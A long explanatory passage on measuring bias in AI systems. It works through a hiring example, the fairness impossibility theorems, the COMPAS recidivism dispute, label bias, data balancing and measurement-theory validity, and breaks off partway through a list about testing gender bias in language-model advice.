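# Measuring bias and fairness in AI systems: process metrics and outcome metrics

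## What outcome metrics and process metrics are

An AI system is biased if it systematically treats groups of people differently, or works better for some groups than for others, in a way that leaves one group worse off without good reason. Most concern is about software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and about software for policing and the courts. The groups are usually protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or policy restricts discrimination.

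An outcome metric is a number computed from what a system outputs, or from what happens to people as a result, and compared across groups. One example is a face recognition program's failure rate for women compared with its failure rate for men. A process metric is a number or recorded fact about how people made the system, such as the share of women in its training data, the source of its labels or the make-up of the team that built it. Since about 2018, researchers and standards bodies have proposed process metrics as a supplement to outcome metrics, but it is less clear how much they add.

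Outcome metrics in this broad sense cover both outputs and outcomes, which *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, treats separately. The output is the system's immediate result, such as a predicted diagnosis. The outcome is what follows from that result, such as the treatment the patient gets once a clinician has accepted or overruled the prediction, and the effect on the patient's health. A laboratory test can measure outputs, but outcomes take longer to measure.

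### How a model learns, and where bias enters

A machine-learning model learns from examples. To build a hiring tool, an employer might collect past applications, turn each one into a list of features (years of experience, degree, previous job) and attach a label, the recorded answer the model has to predict, such as the rating a manager gave that applicant. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes training as a search for the function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y), where x is the features, y is the label and J is the penalty for a wrong answer. The average covers the training examples, not the people the tool will later assess, so poor performance on a group with few examples raises it only slightly. The model also cannot distinguish a fair label from a prejudiced one. Developers hold back some of the data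 for testing, pick a threshold that turns scores into yes or no, and put the tool to use.

Bias can enter before there is any data, when someone decides what to predict. Leslie and colleagues describe a case, based on research by Ziad Obermeyer and others, in which hospital administrators wanted to refer the neediest patients to special care and used a model that measured need by past medical costs. Patients from racial minorities faced more obstacles to getting treatment, so their costs were lower, and the model scored them as less needy than equally ill patients from the majority.

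Data collection can also introduce bias. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large public image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from Pakistan or India. Sampling in exact proportion to the population does not fix this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will still supply only 5% of the examples.

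Developers also use stand-ins for things they cannot observe, such as arrests in place of crime or prescriptions in place of pain. *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of "employment suitability". A hiring model might infer it from previous pay, participation in certain sports or the distance between home and workplace. Using distance can penalise whole neighbourhoods.

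Harm can also arise when developers fit one model to groups whose data follow different patterns, as with a disease that progresses differently in women and men. Testing can miss a failure if the test data include too few of the people on whom the model fails. Once a model is in use, a judge may interpret its risk score in a way that the developers did not plan for. Even accurate data can cause harm if they reflect an unequal world. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that matched this share would return nearly all men. Suresh and Guttag count six such sources of harm. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises a later version of their framework, which adds a seventh source, modelling choices that widen gaps in performance between groups.

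### A hiring tool measured by its outputs

Suppose a hiring tool screens 500 applicants from group A, of whom 250 are qualified, and 500 from group B, of whom 150 are qualified. The tool selects 250 people from A, of whom 200 are qualified, and 120 from B, of whom 96 are qualified.

| Metric | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group who are qualified | 250/500 = 50% | 150/500 = 30% |
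| Selection rate | Share of the group the tool selects | 250/500 = 50% | 120/500 = 24% |
| True positive rate | Among the qualified, share selected | 200/250 = 80% | 96/150 = 64% |
| False positive rate | Among the unqualified, share selected | 50/250 = 20% | 24/350 = 6.9% |
| Precision | Among the selected, share qualified | 200/250 = 80% | 96/120 = 80% |

The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. For group B it is 24/50, or 0.48. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools define the ratio this way and allow a version based on scores for tools that rank applicants. American employment regulators have long used a rough threshold, the four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and the tool's ratio for group B is far below that.

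Each row of the table is used in a definition of fairness, except the base rate, which describes the applicants and not the tool. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, equalised odds requires equal true and false positive rates, and predictive parity requires equal precision. The tool meets predictive parity exactly and fails the other three. A qualified applicant from B has a 64% chance of selection, compared with 80% for a qualified applicant from A, and an unqualified applicant from A is about three times as likely to be selected as an unqualified one from B. An employer who looks only at the people it selected will not notice these differences, because four in five are qualified in both groups.

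The metrics also require different data. Selection rates require only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group. Precision requires finding out which of the 370 people selected were qualified. True and false positive rates also require knowing which of the 630 people rejected were qualified. In this example 104 were, but a real employer seldom learns this. The label "qualified" may also be inaccurate. If it means "rated highly by a past manager", and the managers underrated group B, then the count of 150 is too low and every row except the selection rate is wrong.

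### The same tool described by how it came about

A process record for this tool would contain facts of another kind:

- How many of the past applications in the training data came from group A and how many from group B, and from which years and offices.
- What the label was (a manager's rating, a hiring decision, later job performance) and why the developers chose it.
- Who assigned the labels, with what instructions, and whether anyone checked one rater against another.
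- Which features the developers kept and which they dropped.
- Who built the tool, who reviewed it before release, and whether the reviewers had the power to stop it.

Some process metrics are counts and could be used to calculate a score. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, suggests a "diversity rating audit" of training data that combines age, gender and ethnicity. Many others are yes-or-no facts or written descriptions. In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew on 40 academic studies and 24 other documents to compile eleven process metrics for accountability, including whether an organisation has defined roles and responsibilities. They separate these from resource metrics (the tools available) and product metrics (the resulting artefacts), and acknowledge that their metrics so far are mostly yes-or-no.

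The contents of such a record don't affect the figures in the table. Two tools could produce identical tables even if one was trained on 50 carefully labeled applications from group B and the other on 50,000 carelessly labeled ones.

### Where the proposals came from

The best-known proposal for documenting data is *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). It proposes that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do to give their operating characteristics and test results. The dataset's creators answer questions about which subpopulations it identifies and in what proportions, how they obtained the labels, who collected the data, how much those people were paid and whether the people described consented. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers, because one aim is to make creators stop and think. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet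 does not prove what a dataset contains. More recently, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations not to admit any training dataset to their registries without a datasheet.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, extended the idea from data to the whole development process. They point out that outside auditors can usually query a system and see its outputs but cannot inspect the training data or intermediate models, which companies protect as trade secrets. They proposed an internal audit that produces documents at every stage, modelled on the design history file that American medical device makers must keep. They also warned that yes-or-no checklists can turn into box-ticking, a risk that applies to a catalogue of mostly binary metrics.

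NIST gave the argument a vocabulary. In the final version of its guidance, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, divide AI bias into three categories:

- Systemic bias comes from the procedures and practices of institutions that favour some groups, which can happen with no prejudice on anyone's part when the majority simply follows existing rules.
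- Statistical and computational bias comes from samples that do not represent the population, and from errors in how a model processes them.
- Human bias comes from systematic errors in people's thinking, such as a tendency to look for confirming evidence, both in those who design a system and in those who use it.

They complain that remedies focus on the statistical category and overlook the other two. They do not claim that attention to people would be enough, and they caution that people who are aware of a bias cannot necessarily control it.

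A separate argument is that more diverse development teams would build less biased systems. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, observed that many of the groups under-represented in computing's datasets are also under-represented in the field itself. In a 2018 survey of doctoral programmes in the United States and Canada, 77.7% of computer science students were men, 2.0% were Black and 1.7% were Latino. They argue that more varied teams would have anticipated several known failures, such as face analysis software that worked poorly on darker-skinned women. This argument relies on hindsight, and their evidence that diversity improves results comes from other fields, including hospitals and company management. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) makes a stronger claim on no better evidence, that a diverse team "can effectively eliminate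 bias". In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), practitioners name homogeneous teams as a warning sign of bias, but this shows only that they hold the belief, and experiments are needed to test whether it is correct.

### Four claims for process metrics

The case for recording process facts alongside outcome metrics comes down to four claims, which are largely independent of one another.

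1. Developers often cannot measure outcomes before release. They can run the hiring tool on old applications and fill in a table of outputs, but how the selected people fare in the job takes years to learn. By the time outside auditors have real outcomes to examine, as Raji and colleagues note, the system has already affected people. The economist Susan Athey made a related point at a 2019 workshop on which Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, report: nobody evaluating an education programme can wait ten years for earnings data, so researchers rely on short-term measures that predict the long-term ones. Process facts are available early. Athey's argument supports using them only if they do predict outcomes.

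2. Outcome metrics conflict, and someone has to interpret them. The hiring tool is fair by precision and unfair by selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, and no calculation can say which of them should count. Communications of the ACM's *Finding the Fairness in AI* quotes Nikola Konstantinov of ETH Zürich, who calls the question of whether a model is unfair "essentially juridical". Equal numbers need interpretation too. Kuhlman and colleagues give the example of patients who receive treatment at the same rate in every group while some unmeasured factor, such as doctors' lower trust in how certain groups of patients use pain medication, still shapes their results. Knowing where the labels came from helps an analyst decide which figures to trust. It does not make the conflict go away.

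3. Process facts point to causes and remedies. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with an invented pair of engineers. One has a smile detector that misses smiles on women; she collects more pictures of women and the detector improves. Her colleague has a hiring model that rarely rates women as suitable, so he collects more data on women too, and nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings that already disfavour women. Both had begun with an outcome metric showing a gap, and only the source of the labels distinguished the two cases. The low true positive rate for group B could likewise come from too few examples, from prejudiced ratings or from a feature such as distance to work. A process record narrows the list of suspects. To convict one of them, somebody still has to change it and measure again.

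4. Output tests find only the harms their designers thought of. NIST's guidance gives disability as an example: an assessment can screen out a capable individual because of that person's particular disability even when disabled applicants as a group score as well as others. Leslie and colleagues describe a model that invited patients for cervical screening if their records read "female" and gave an age from 25 to 64. It missed transgender patients who had a cervix but whose records read "male", and since the developers had used no field for sex recorded at birth, no comparison of the groups in the data would have exposed the gap. Someone asking how the developers chose their categories might have. The claim is weaker than it looks, though, because people also write the process questions, and they have blind spots of their own.

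### The opposing view

On one view, only outcomes matter to the people affected, and a process metric is at best a proxy for outcomes. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects gains nothing from learning that its training data were balanced or its team diverse. British equality law partly reflects this view. The Equality and Human Rights Commission explains in a passage it contributed to the Turing workbook that public bodies must consider an AI system's likely impact on protected groups before using it and must also monitor its actual impact afterwards, which may lead them to stop using it.

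Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in 1975 that monetary indicators stopped tracking inflation after central banks began to target them. At the 2019 workshop, Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco applied it to diversity statistics, which measure who works at a company but not whether anyone listens to them. She gave the example of Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company that consulted Indigenous people about a development project. The company adopted none of their 14 recommendations, then mentioned the consultation repeatedly in its 1,500-page report. A process metric that counted consultations would have recorded this one as a success.

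Outcome metrics are open to the same abuse. If the employer in the example is told to reach an impact ratio of 0.8, it can select 80 more people from group B, all of them unqualified. The selection rate for B rises to 40% and the ratio reaches the threshold, but precision for B falls from 80% to 48% and no additional qualified applicants from B are selected. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) derives mathematically that the damage from targeting a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal varies with the goal. Goodhart's law alone therefore does not favour one kind of metric over the other.

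How a decision is made can matter in its own right, so the view that only outcomes matter is also too strong. American law prohibits both disparate treatment, which means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm from a neutral-looking practice. An applicant rejected because of her race has a complaint about how the decision was made, even if every row of the table is equal. But the most commonly proposed process metrics, the make-up of the data and of the team, do not record such wrongs. They are proxies, as the opposing view holds, and their value depends on whether they predict or explain what happens to people.

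## What theorems show about outcome metrics and balanced data

The hiring tool in the example has equal precision in the two groups, but its other rates differ. It finds 80% of the qualified applicants in group A but only 64% of those in group B, a shortcoming its developers could fix. However, they could not make all the rates equal unless the tool selected no unqualified applicants, because the metrics depend mathematically on one another and on the base rates.

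### Why the metrics conflict

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p, so that pN of them are qualified. The tool selects a share of these equal to its true positive rate. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − precision)/precision unqualified people. At a precision of 80% that is one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. Multiplying these quantities gives the number of unqualified people selected, and dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of unqualified people in the group, gives the false positive rate:

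false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

Suppose the developers improve the tool until it selects 80% of the qualified people in both groups, with precision still at 80%. In group A, where half the applicants are qualified, the false positive rate must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. In group B, where 30% are qualified, it must be 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 8.6%. No choice of features or training method can change these false positive rates unless precision, the share of qualified people selected, or the share of applicants who are qualified also changes. The selection rates also remain unequal, at 50% and 30%, so the improved tool still fails the four-fifths rule.

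Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to prove a general result. If two groups have different base rates and a tool has equal precision in both, its false positive rate and its false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate) cannot both be equal across the groups. The exception that matters is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Everyone else has to give something up, and in the hiring example the options are these:

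- Keep precision and false positive rates equal. A qualified applicant from A then has only three sevenths of the chance of a qualified applicant from B.
- Keep precision and true positive rates equal, and accept false positive rates of 20% and 8.6%.
- Keep true and false positive rates equal, at 80% and 20%. Precision in group B then falls to 63%, so more than a third of the people selected from B are unqualified.

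COMPAS, the tool that prompted this work, produces a score and not a yes or no, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% are positive cases (people for whom the predicted thing is true).
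- Balance for the positive class: positive cases receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negative cases receive the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, and let x and y be the average scores of positive and negative cases, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

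The result applies to human judges as much as to software, because the proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores. More data would not help, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the true probability for every combination of features is already known. They also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions.

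The theorems guarantee a conflict, but its size depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are. If 48% of group B were qualified instead of 30%, the improved tool's false positive rates would be 20% and 18.5%, a gap that few people would object to.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that Northpointe sold to American courts, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who had reoffended within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the tool was right about equally often for Black and white defendants but made different kinds of mistakes for each. Northpointe replied that the proper test was precision, which was similar for both groups. The table below gives both sides'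 figures, with "flagged" meaning a score above 4.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows, and Northpointe based its case on the last. The figures are compatible, since putting the base rates, precisions and true positive rates into the identity gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, which match ProPublica's apart from rounding.

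Critics said ProPublica had set the threshold too low and should have flagged only scores above 7. Chouldechova found that the error rates were still far apart at that threshold. Differences in criminal history do not explain the whole gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

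*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica's dataset included reoffenders whom a consistent cutoff date would have excluded. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes precision, which Northpointe used, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica used. Each of those two rates is a share of people with the same outcome, and including the extra reoffenders does little to alter it.

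These gaps can affect sentences if judges act on the scores. Chouldechova showed that if a flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average sentences of Black and white defendants who do not reoffend differ by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if a flag added a year, Black defendants who do not reoffend would receive sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who do not reoffend.

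Closing the gap in false positive rates while holding precision for Black defendants at the white level of 59% would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. Chouldechova thought it preferable, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, and she found that even a small difference in precision allows a wide range of error rates. The identity implies that giving Black defendants white defendants' current error rates would raise precision for Black defendants to about 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants. One way to do this is to use a different threshold for each race, but a defendant could then object that the court had treated him differently because of his race.

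The theorems don't establish which metric is right, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation about how to handle the conflict. A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge interpreting a score has most reason to care about precision. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. That range leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

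### Small groups

Any rate estimated from a sample has a margin of error. If a tool selects 80% of the 50 qualified people in a group, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 11 percentage points either way. The tool's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

Comparing two groups increases the uncertainty, because both rates have sampling error. In the original hiring example, the true positive rates differ by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the gap is probably real. An employer with the same rates but a tenth as many applicants would have a margin of 29 points and could not tell which group the tool favoured, if either. Dividing people by two characteristics at once, such as sex and race or age and disability, quickly produces groups this small.

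Researchers have this problem with standard datasets. German Credit, a widely used collection of loan records, covers only 1,000 people. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, trained an ordinary model on it five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the records for testing. The gap in error rates between women and men averaged 21 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 11 points across the five tests. A developer who ran only one test might have reported either a serious problem or a modest one.

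Counting the members of each group in the training and test data involves no sampling error. This is a modest reason to record the counts, mainly because readers can use them to judge how far to rely on an outcome metric.

### Biased labels

Larger samples do not correct wrong labels. Suppose that managers underrated group B in the example of the improved hiring tool, which selects 80% of the applicants recorded as qualified in each group. Group B has 250 qualified people, as many as group A, but the records show only 150. The tool selects 120 of those 150, plus 30 people not recorded as qualified. Even if all 30 were underrated, the tool has selected only 150 of the 250 qualified people in B, or 60%. An auditor using the records would report a true positive rate of 80% for both groups.

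COMPAS may have this problem. Chouldechova points out that researchers can only see which reoffenders were caught. In the FBI's statistics for 2015, police forces solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the "did not reoffend" column probably did reoffend. If the police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of the other, every row of the table above is unreliable.

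Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, worked out what can be inferred from biased data. They imagine a fair world and a biased process that distorts the data before developers see them. Under label bias, the process changes some people's labels, and under selection bias, it leaves some people out of the data. In both cases, the probability depends on a person's group and true label. They give the Dutch tax administration's fraud detection system, which falsely accused thousands of parents, as a possible example of selection bias. Its data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people.

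One of their theorems concerns a fair world where the groups have equal base rates. Suppose positive cases from one group are more likely than others to go missing from the data, while the other group is unaffected. A model that predicted everyone's true probability exactly would still, on average, predict lower probabilities for the first group when tested on the biased data, because the people from that group who remain in the data have weaker features. A developer who forced this gap to zero would move away from the fair model.

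The data can sometimes rule out an explanation. Favier and colleagues invented a dataset in which no men with a bachelor's degree have a favourable label, but three quarters of those with a master's and all of those with a doctorate do. For women the shares are zero, one half and two thirds, which is two thirds of the men's share at every level. Label bias could not have produced this pattern if women and men had equal base rates overall. It could have done so if women and men with the same degree were equally qualified and someone wrongly marked down a third of the qualified women. But the pattern could also have arisen without label bias, if women with a master's or doctorate were really less likely to be qualified than men with the same degree. The theorems assume that bias depends only on group and label, which is rarely exactly true. Even when it is, many different corrections are consistent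 with the same data, and choosing among them takes outside information about who assigned the labels and how. This is the best formal argument for process records, and it supports keeping records about labels more than counts of groups.

### Equal outputs on different grounds

Even with accurate labels and large groups, equal outputs do not show that a model used the same criteria for both groups. A lender could assess men mainly on their credit scores and women mainly on their employment history, and still approve the same share of each group. Popoola and Sheppard argue that American credit law prohibits this as disparate treatment, regardless of the approval rates.

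To look for it, they matched each loan applicant with the most financially similar applicant from the other group who had the same label. They then used integrated gradients, which divides a model's score among the features that produced it, and compared the results for the two applicants. If the model made the same decision about both but the features' contributions to their scores were very different, they classified the case as "same decision, different reasoning".

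One of their datasets contains American mortgage records from 2024, grouped into white and non-white applicants. An ordinary model's error rates differed by only 0.6 points between the groups, yet it fell into the "different reasoning" category for about half of the applicants. On German Credit, the share was 68% for an ordinary model and 92% for one whose thresholds the researchers had adjusted to equalise error rates. Penalising inconsistent reasoning during training cut the share to 1% on the mortgage data and 17% on German Credit, but slightly reduced accuracy.

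The figure of one half is uncertain. Matched applicants are similar but not identical, so some of the difference in reasoning may reflect real differences between them, and the share depends on where one draws the line between similar and different. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that another way of attributing scores to features might give different results, and that experts have to decide which features count as financial. The mortgage model distinguishes positive from negative cases almost perfectly, which is one of the exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Near-perfect prediction automatically makes error gaps small, so the experiment does not show that less accurate lending models would look as fair.

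Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, explain how a model can produce equal outputs for two groups while reasoning differently about each. They trained models on seven datasets, one of them synthetic, and used three standard methods to equalise selection rates. The rates became much closer, but the reasoning still differed between the groups. On the COMPAS data and law school records, where the reasoning had been relatively consistent, it became inconsistent. The models had learned to favour the disadvantaged group just enough to offset the bias in the data. The researchers also built a simpler model in which they set the weight on group membership by hand. As they moved the weight against the advantaged group, the gap in selection rates shrank and then grew again.

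Consistent reasoning does not guarantee equal outputs either. When Wang and colleagues trained for consistent reasoning, the average gap in selection rates fell from 19 to 12 points, but on the COMPAS data it rose from 24 to 26. They measure consistency by the p-value of a statistical test on 100 matched pairs, but a high p-value means only that the test failed to find a difference.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) raise a more basic objection in a survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They define reasoning as fair when, for people with the same relevant features, the explanations have the same distribution in every group. They argue that nobody can certify this by analysing a finished model's behaviour from outside, because different causal explanations can fit the same observations. Other researchers have built discriminatory models that looked harmless when explained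 with SHAP and LIME, two popular explanation tools. So although a large difference in reasoning between groups is a reason to investigate, a small one does not show that the model reasons fairly.

These metrics describe a finished model's reasoning, so they are not process metrics. A process record would not show the problem directly, but an investigator could use a list of the features the developers kept to decide where to look.

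### What balancing the data can and cannot do

Process metrics also have formal limits. Developers are often advised to balance their data, and they can easily report balance as a number. But "balanced" can mean several things, and balancing one quantity can unbalance another.

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which balancing the labels unbalances the groups. A quarter of the cases in a dataset are positive, and a group Z contains all of the positive cases and a third of the negative ones. With 1,200 cases, that makes 300 positives, all in Z, and 900 negatives, of whom 300 are in Z, so Z is exactly half of the data. To balance the labels, a developer discards 600 negatives at random. That leaves 300 positives and 300 negatives, of whom 100 are in Z, so Z is now 400 of the 600 cases, or two thirds. (The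 paper prints one third, but its own formula gives two thirds.) The link between group and label is also stronger, because the base rate in Z has risen from 50% to 75% while the rate outside Z is still zero.

Joint balancing avoids this by making the label independent of the group. The developer weights each combination of label and group by the share it would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual share. If the hiring tool's training data had the same make-up as its 1,000 applicants, each qualified person from B would count as 1.33 people and each qualified person from A as 0.8. Unqualified people would be reweighted in the same way, and both groups would have a base rate of 40%. In the example with group Z, joint balancing is impossible because there are no positive cases outside Z to give more weight to. Reweighting also doesn't correct labels, so a qualified woman whom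 managers wrongly marked down would still count as unqualified.

Schrouff and colleagues proved that joint balancing yields a model that is both accurate and stable, in the sense that it performs equally well however strongly group and label are linked where it is used, if two conditions hold:

- Once the label is known, the features that are relevant to it carry no information about the group.
- Once the group is known, the remaining features carry no information about the label or about the relevant features.

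Both conditions usually hold when the label causes the features and the link between label and group is accidental. Handwritten digit recognition is an example, because the intended digit determines the shape on the page. Schrouff and colleagues added coloured noise to images of digits, using colour to represent group membership, and linked colour to digit in the training data but not in the test data. Joint balancing raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of colour and label from 38% to 84%.

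Their theory also predicts failures, and they produced each of them:

- A second hidden factor is linked to the label. When they added a green cross whose position was related to the digit, balancing on colour left the model relying on the cross.
- Features mix group and label. When the colour of the noise depended on both, accuracy for the worst-served combination fell to zero.
- The features cause the label, as when readers judge whether a review is helpful from its text. Balancing made the model fairer but meant that it was no longer as accurate as it could be.

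A hiring tool trained on managers' ratings is probably like the review example, since managers rate applicants on their records. If the managers also hold group B to a higher standard, the people from B with good ratings will be stronger, on average, than the people from A with good ratings. Reweighting the training data to equalise the two groups' ratings then makes applicants from B better qualified in the data than in reality, and a model can learn that false pattern. Schrouff and colleagues found that balancing can also make other remedies less effective. On the review data, a penalty that worked well by itself worked less well after balancing.

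The theory does not show how often real datasets meet the two conditions or how much a model loses when they fail. Answering those questions takes experiments. But the conditions concern what caused the labels and features, and the number of people from each group in the data gives no information about that.

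## Why bias is hard to quantify: the argument from measurement theory

The theorems start from data in which each person's qualification and group membership are already recorded. Nobody can directly observe qualification, fairness or bias. Psychologists and political scientists have long faced the same problem with intelligence and ideology, and they developed measurement theory to deal with it.

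Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought these methods to AI in *Measurement and Fairness*. They use "construct" for anything that people must infer because they cannot observe it. To put a number on a construct, people must operationalize it, which means choosing something observable, such as a manager's rating, and assuming that it is related to the construct in a particular way. Their main claim is that many harms in the literature on AI fairness come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization.

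One of their examples is Universal Credit, a British benefits system that pays people less as their income rises. To measure monthly income, the system added up the wages paid to a claimant in each monthly period, counted from the date they applied. This total could differ from what the person earned in a month, even when the wage data were accurate. For example, someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

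Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms come from a mismatch between the concept a system is meant to measure and how it measures it. They support this with a handful of well-known cases chosen in hindsight, and do not count how many harms have this cause. Some harms have other causes. For example, a face recognition program can fail on dark-skinned women because it learned from few pictures of them, even if nobody disputes whose face is in each picture. But when a model predicts suitability, need or risk, a mismatch is always possible.

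### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it under similar conditions gives a similar result. Moving the start of the one-month window by a few days would have exposed the flaw in Universal Credit. Jacobs and Wallach also describe a model that inferred teachers' effectiveness from their students' test scores and gave one New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A hiring tool would be similarly unreliable if it gave the same CV very different scores on Monday and Friday.

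A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so it also needs validity, the degree to which it captures the construct. The examples below are for a hiring tool that scores applicants' suitability for a job.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible | A tool that ranks a firm's best engineers last fails at a glance |
| Content | The measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Previous pay leaves out skill and brings in past pay discrimination |
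| Convergent | It agrees with sound measures of the same construct | Scores roughly match results on a well-tested work-sample test |
| Discriminant | It does not track constructs it should be independent of | Scores for programming skill do not follow applicants' home addresses |
| Predictive | It predicts related facts that were not used to build it | High scorers do better in the job a year later |
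| Consequential | Using it has acceptable effects | Applicants do not start filling their CVs with keywords |

Jacobs and Wallach list a seventh kind, hypothesis validity, which is hard to separate from predictive validity.

These checks would have exposed the flaw in the model that used medical costs to measure patients' needs. Only 18% of the patients it picked for extra care were Black, which is suspicious in a country where Black people have worse health on average (discriminant validity). Black and white patients with the same predicted costs also differed in how ill they were (predictive validity). Convergent validity is easier to misjudge, because two measures can agree just because they share a flaw. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, even if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

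Validity comes in degrees, and it depends on what people use a score for. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces this view to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test. For example, an impact ratio may be a good way to notice that a new version of a tool selects fewer people from group B than the last version did, but it is a poor way to certify that the tool is fair.

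### Disputes about meaning and disputes about counting

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, which vary with context and sometimes conflict. A researcher who measures a contested construct has to state which understanding the number is meant to capture.

The COMPAS dispute involved both kinds of disagreement. One was over whether ProPublica's data should have included certain reoffenders, a question about counting that a consistent cutoff date could settle. The other was over what fairness means. ProPublica judged the tool by its false positive rates because it wanted both groups to suffer comparable errors, while Northpointe judged it by its precision because it wanted a score to mean the same thing for both. No further data could show that either was mistaken. Jacobs and Wallach object to conducting such arguments in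 mathematics, because defendants and others with the most at stake cannot easily join in.

Another long-running debate is between group fairness, which compares groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. People also disagree about who counts as similar. Two applicants with the same grades may not be similar if one of them worked nights to pay for college.

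Some understandings of fairness cannot be measured by comparing a tool's rates. In the hiring example, half of group A is qualified, but only 30% of group B is. Suppose B's schools are worse. Someone who thinks fairness requires an equal chance to become qualified will object to the difference in schooling, and no adjustment to the tool's selection or error rates will answer that objection.

### From a complaint to a number

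Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turned this argument into a procedure for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. They adapted a framework from political science with four levels, from a vague concept to a set of measurements. Take the complaint "this assistant is biased against women". Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested four language models on advice about job negotiations, and although they did not use the framework, their study fits its levels:

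1. The background concept is everything people might mean by the complaint. The assistant might insult women, give them worse answers, stereotype them or steer them towards lower pay.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition tied to something observable. Here, the assistant is biased if it recommends a lower target salary to a woman than to a man with the same qualifications, experience and job.
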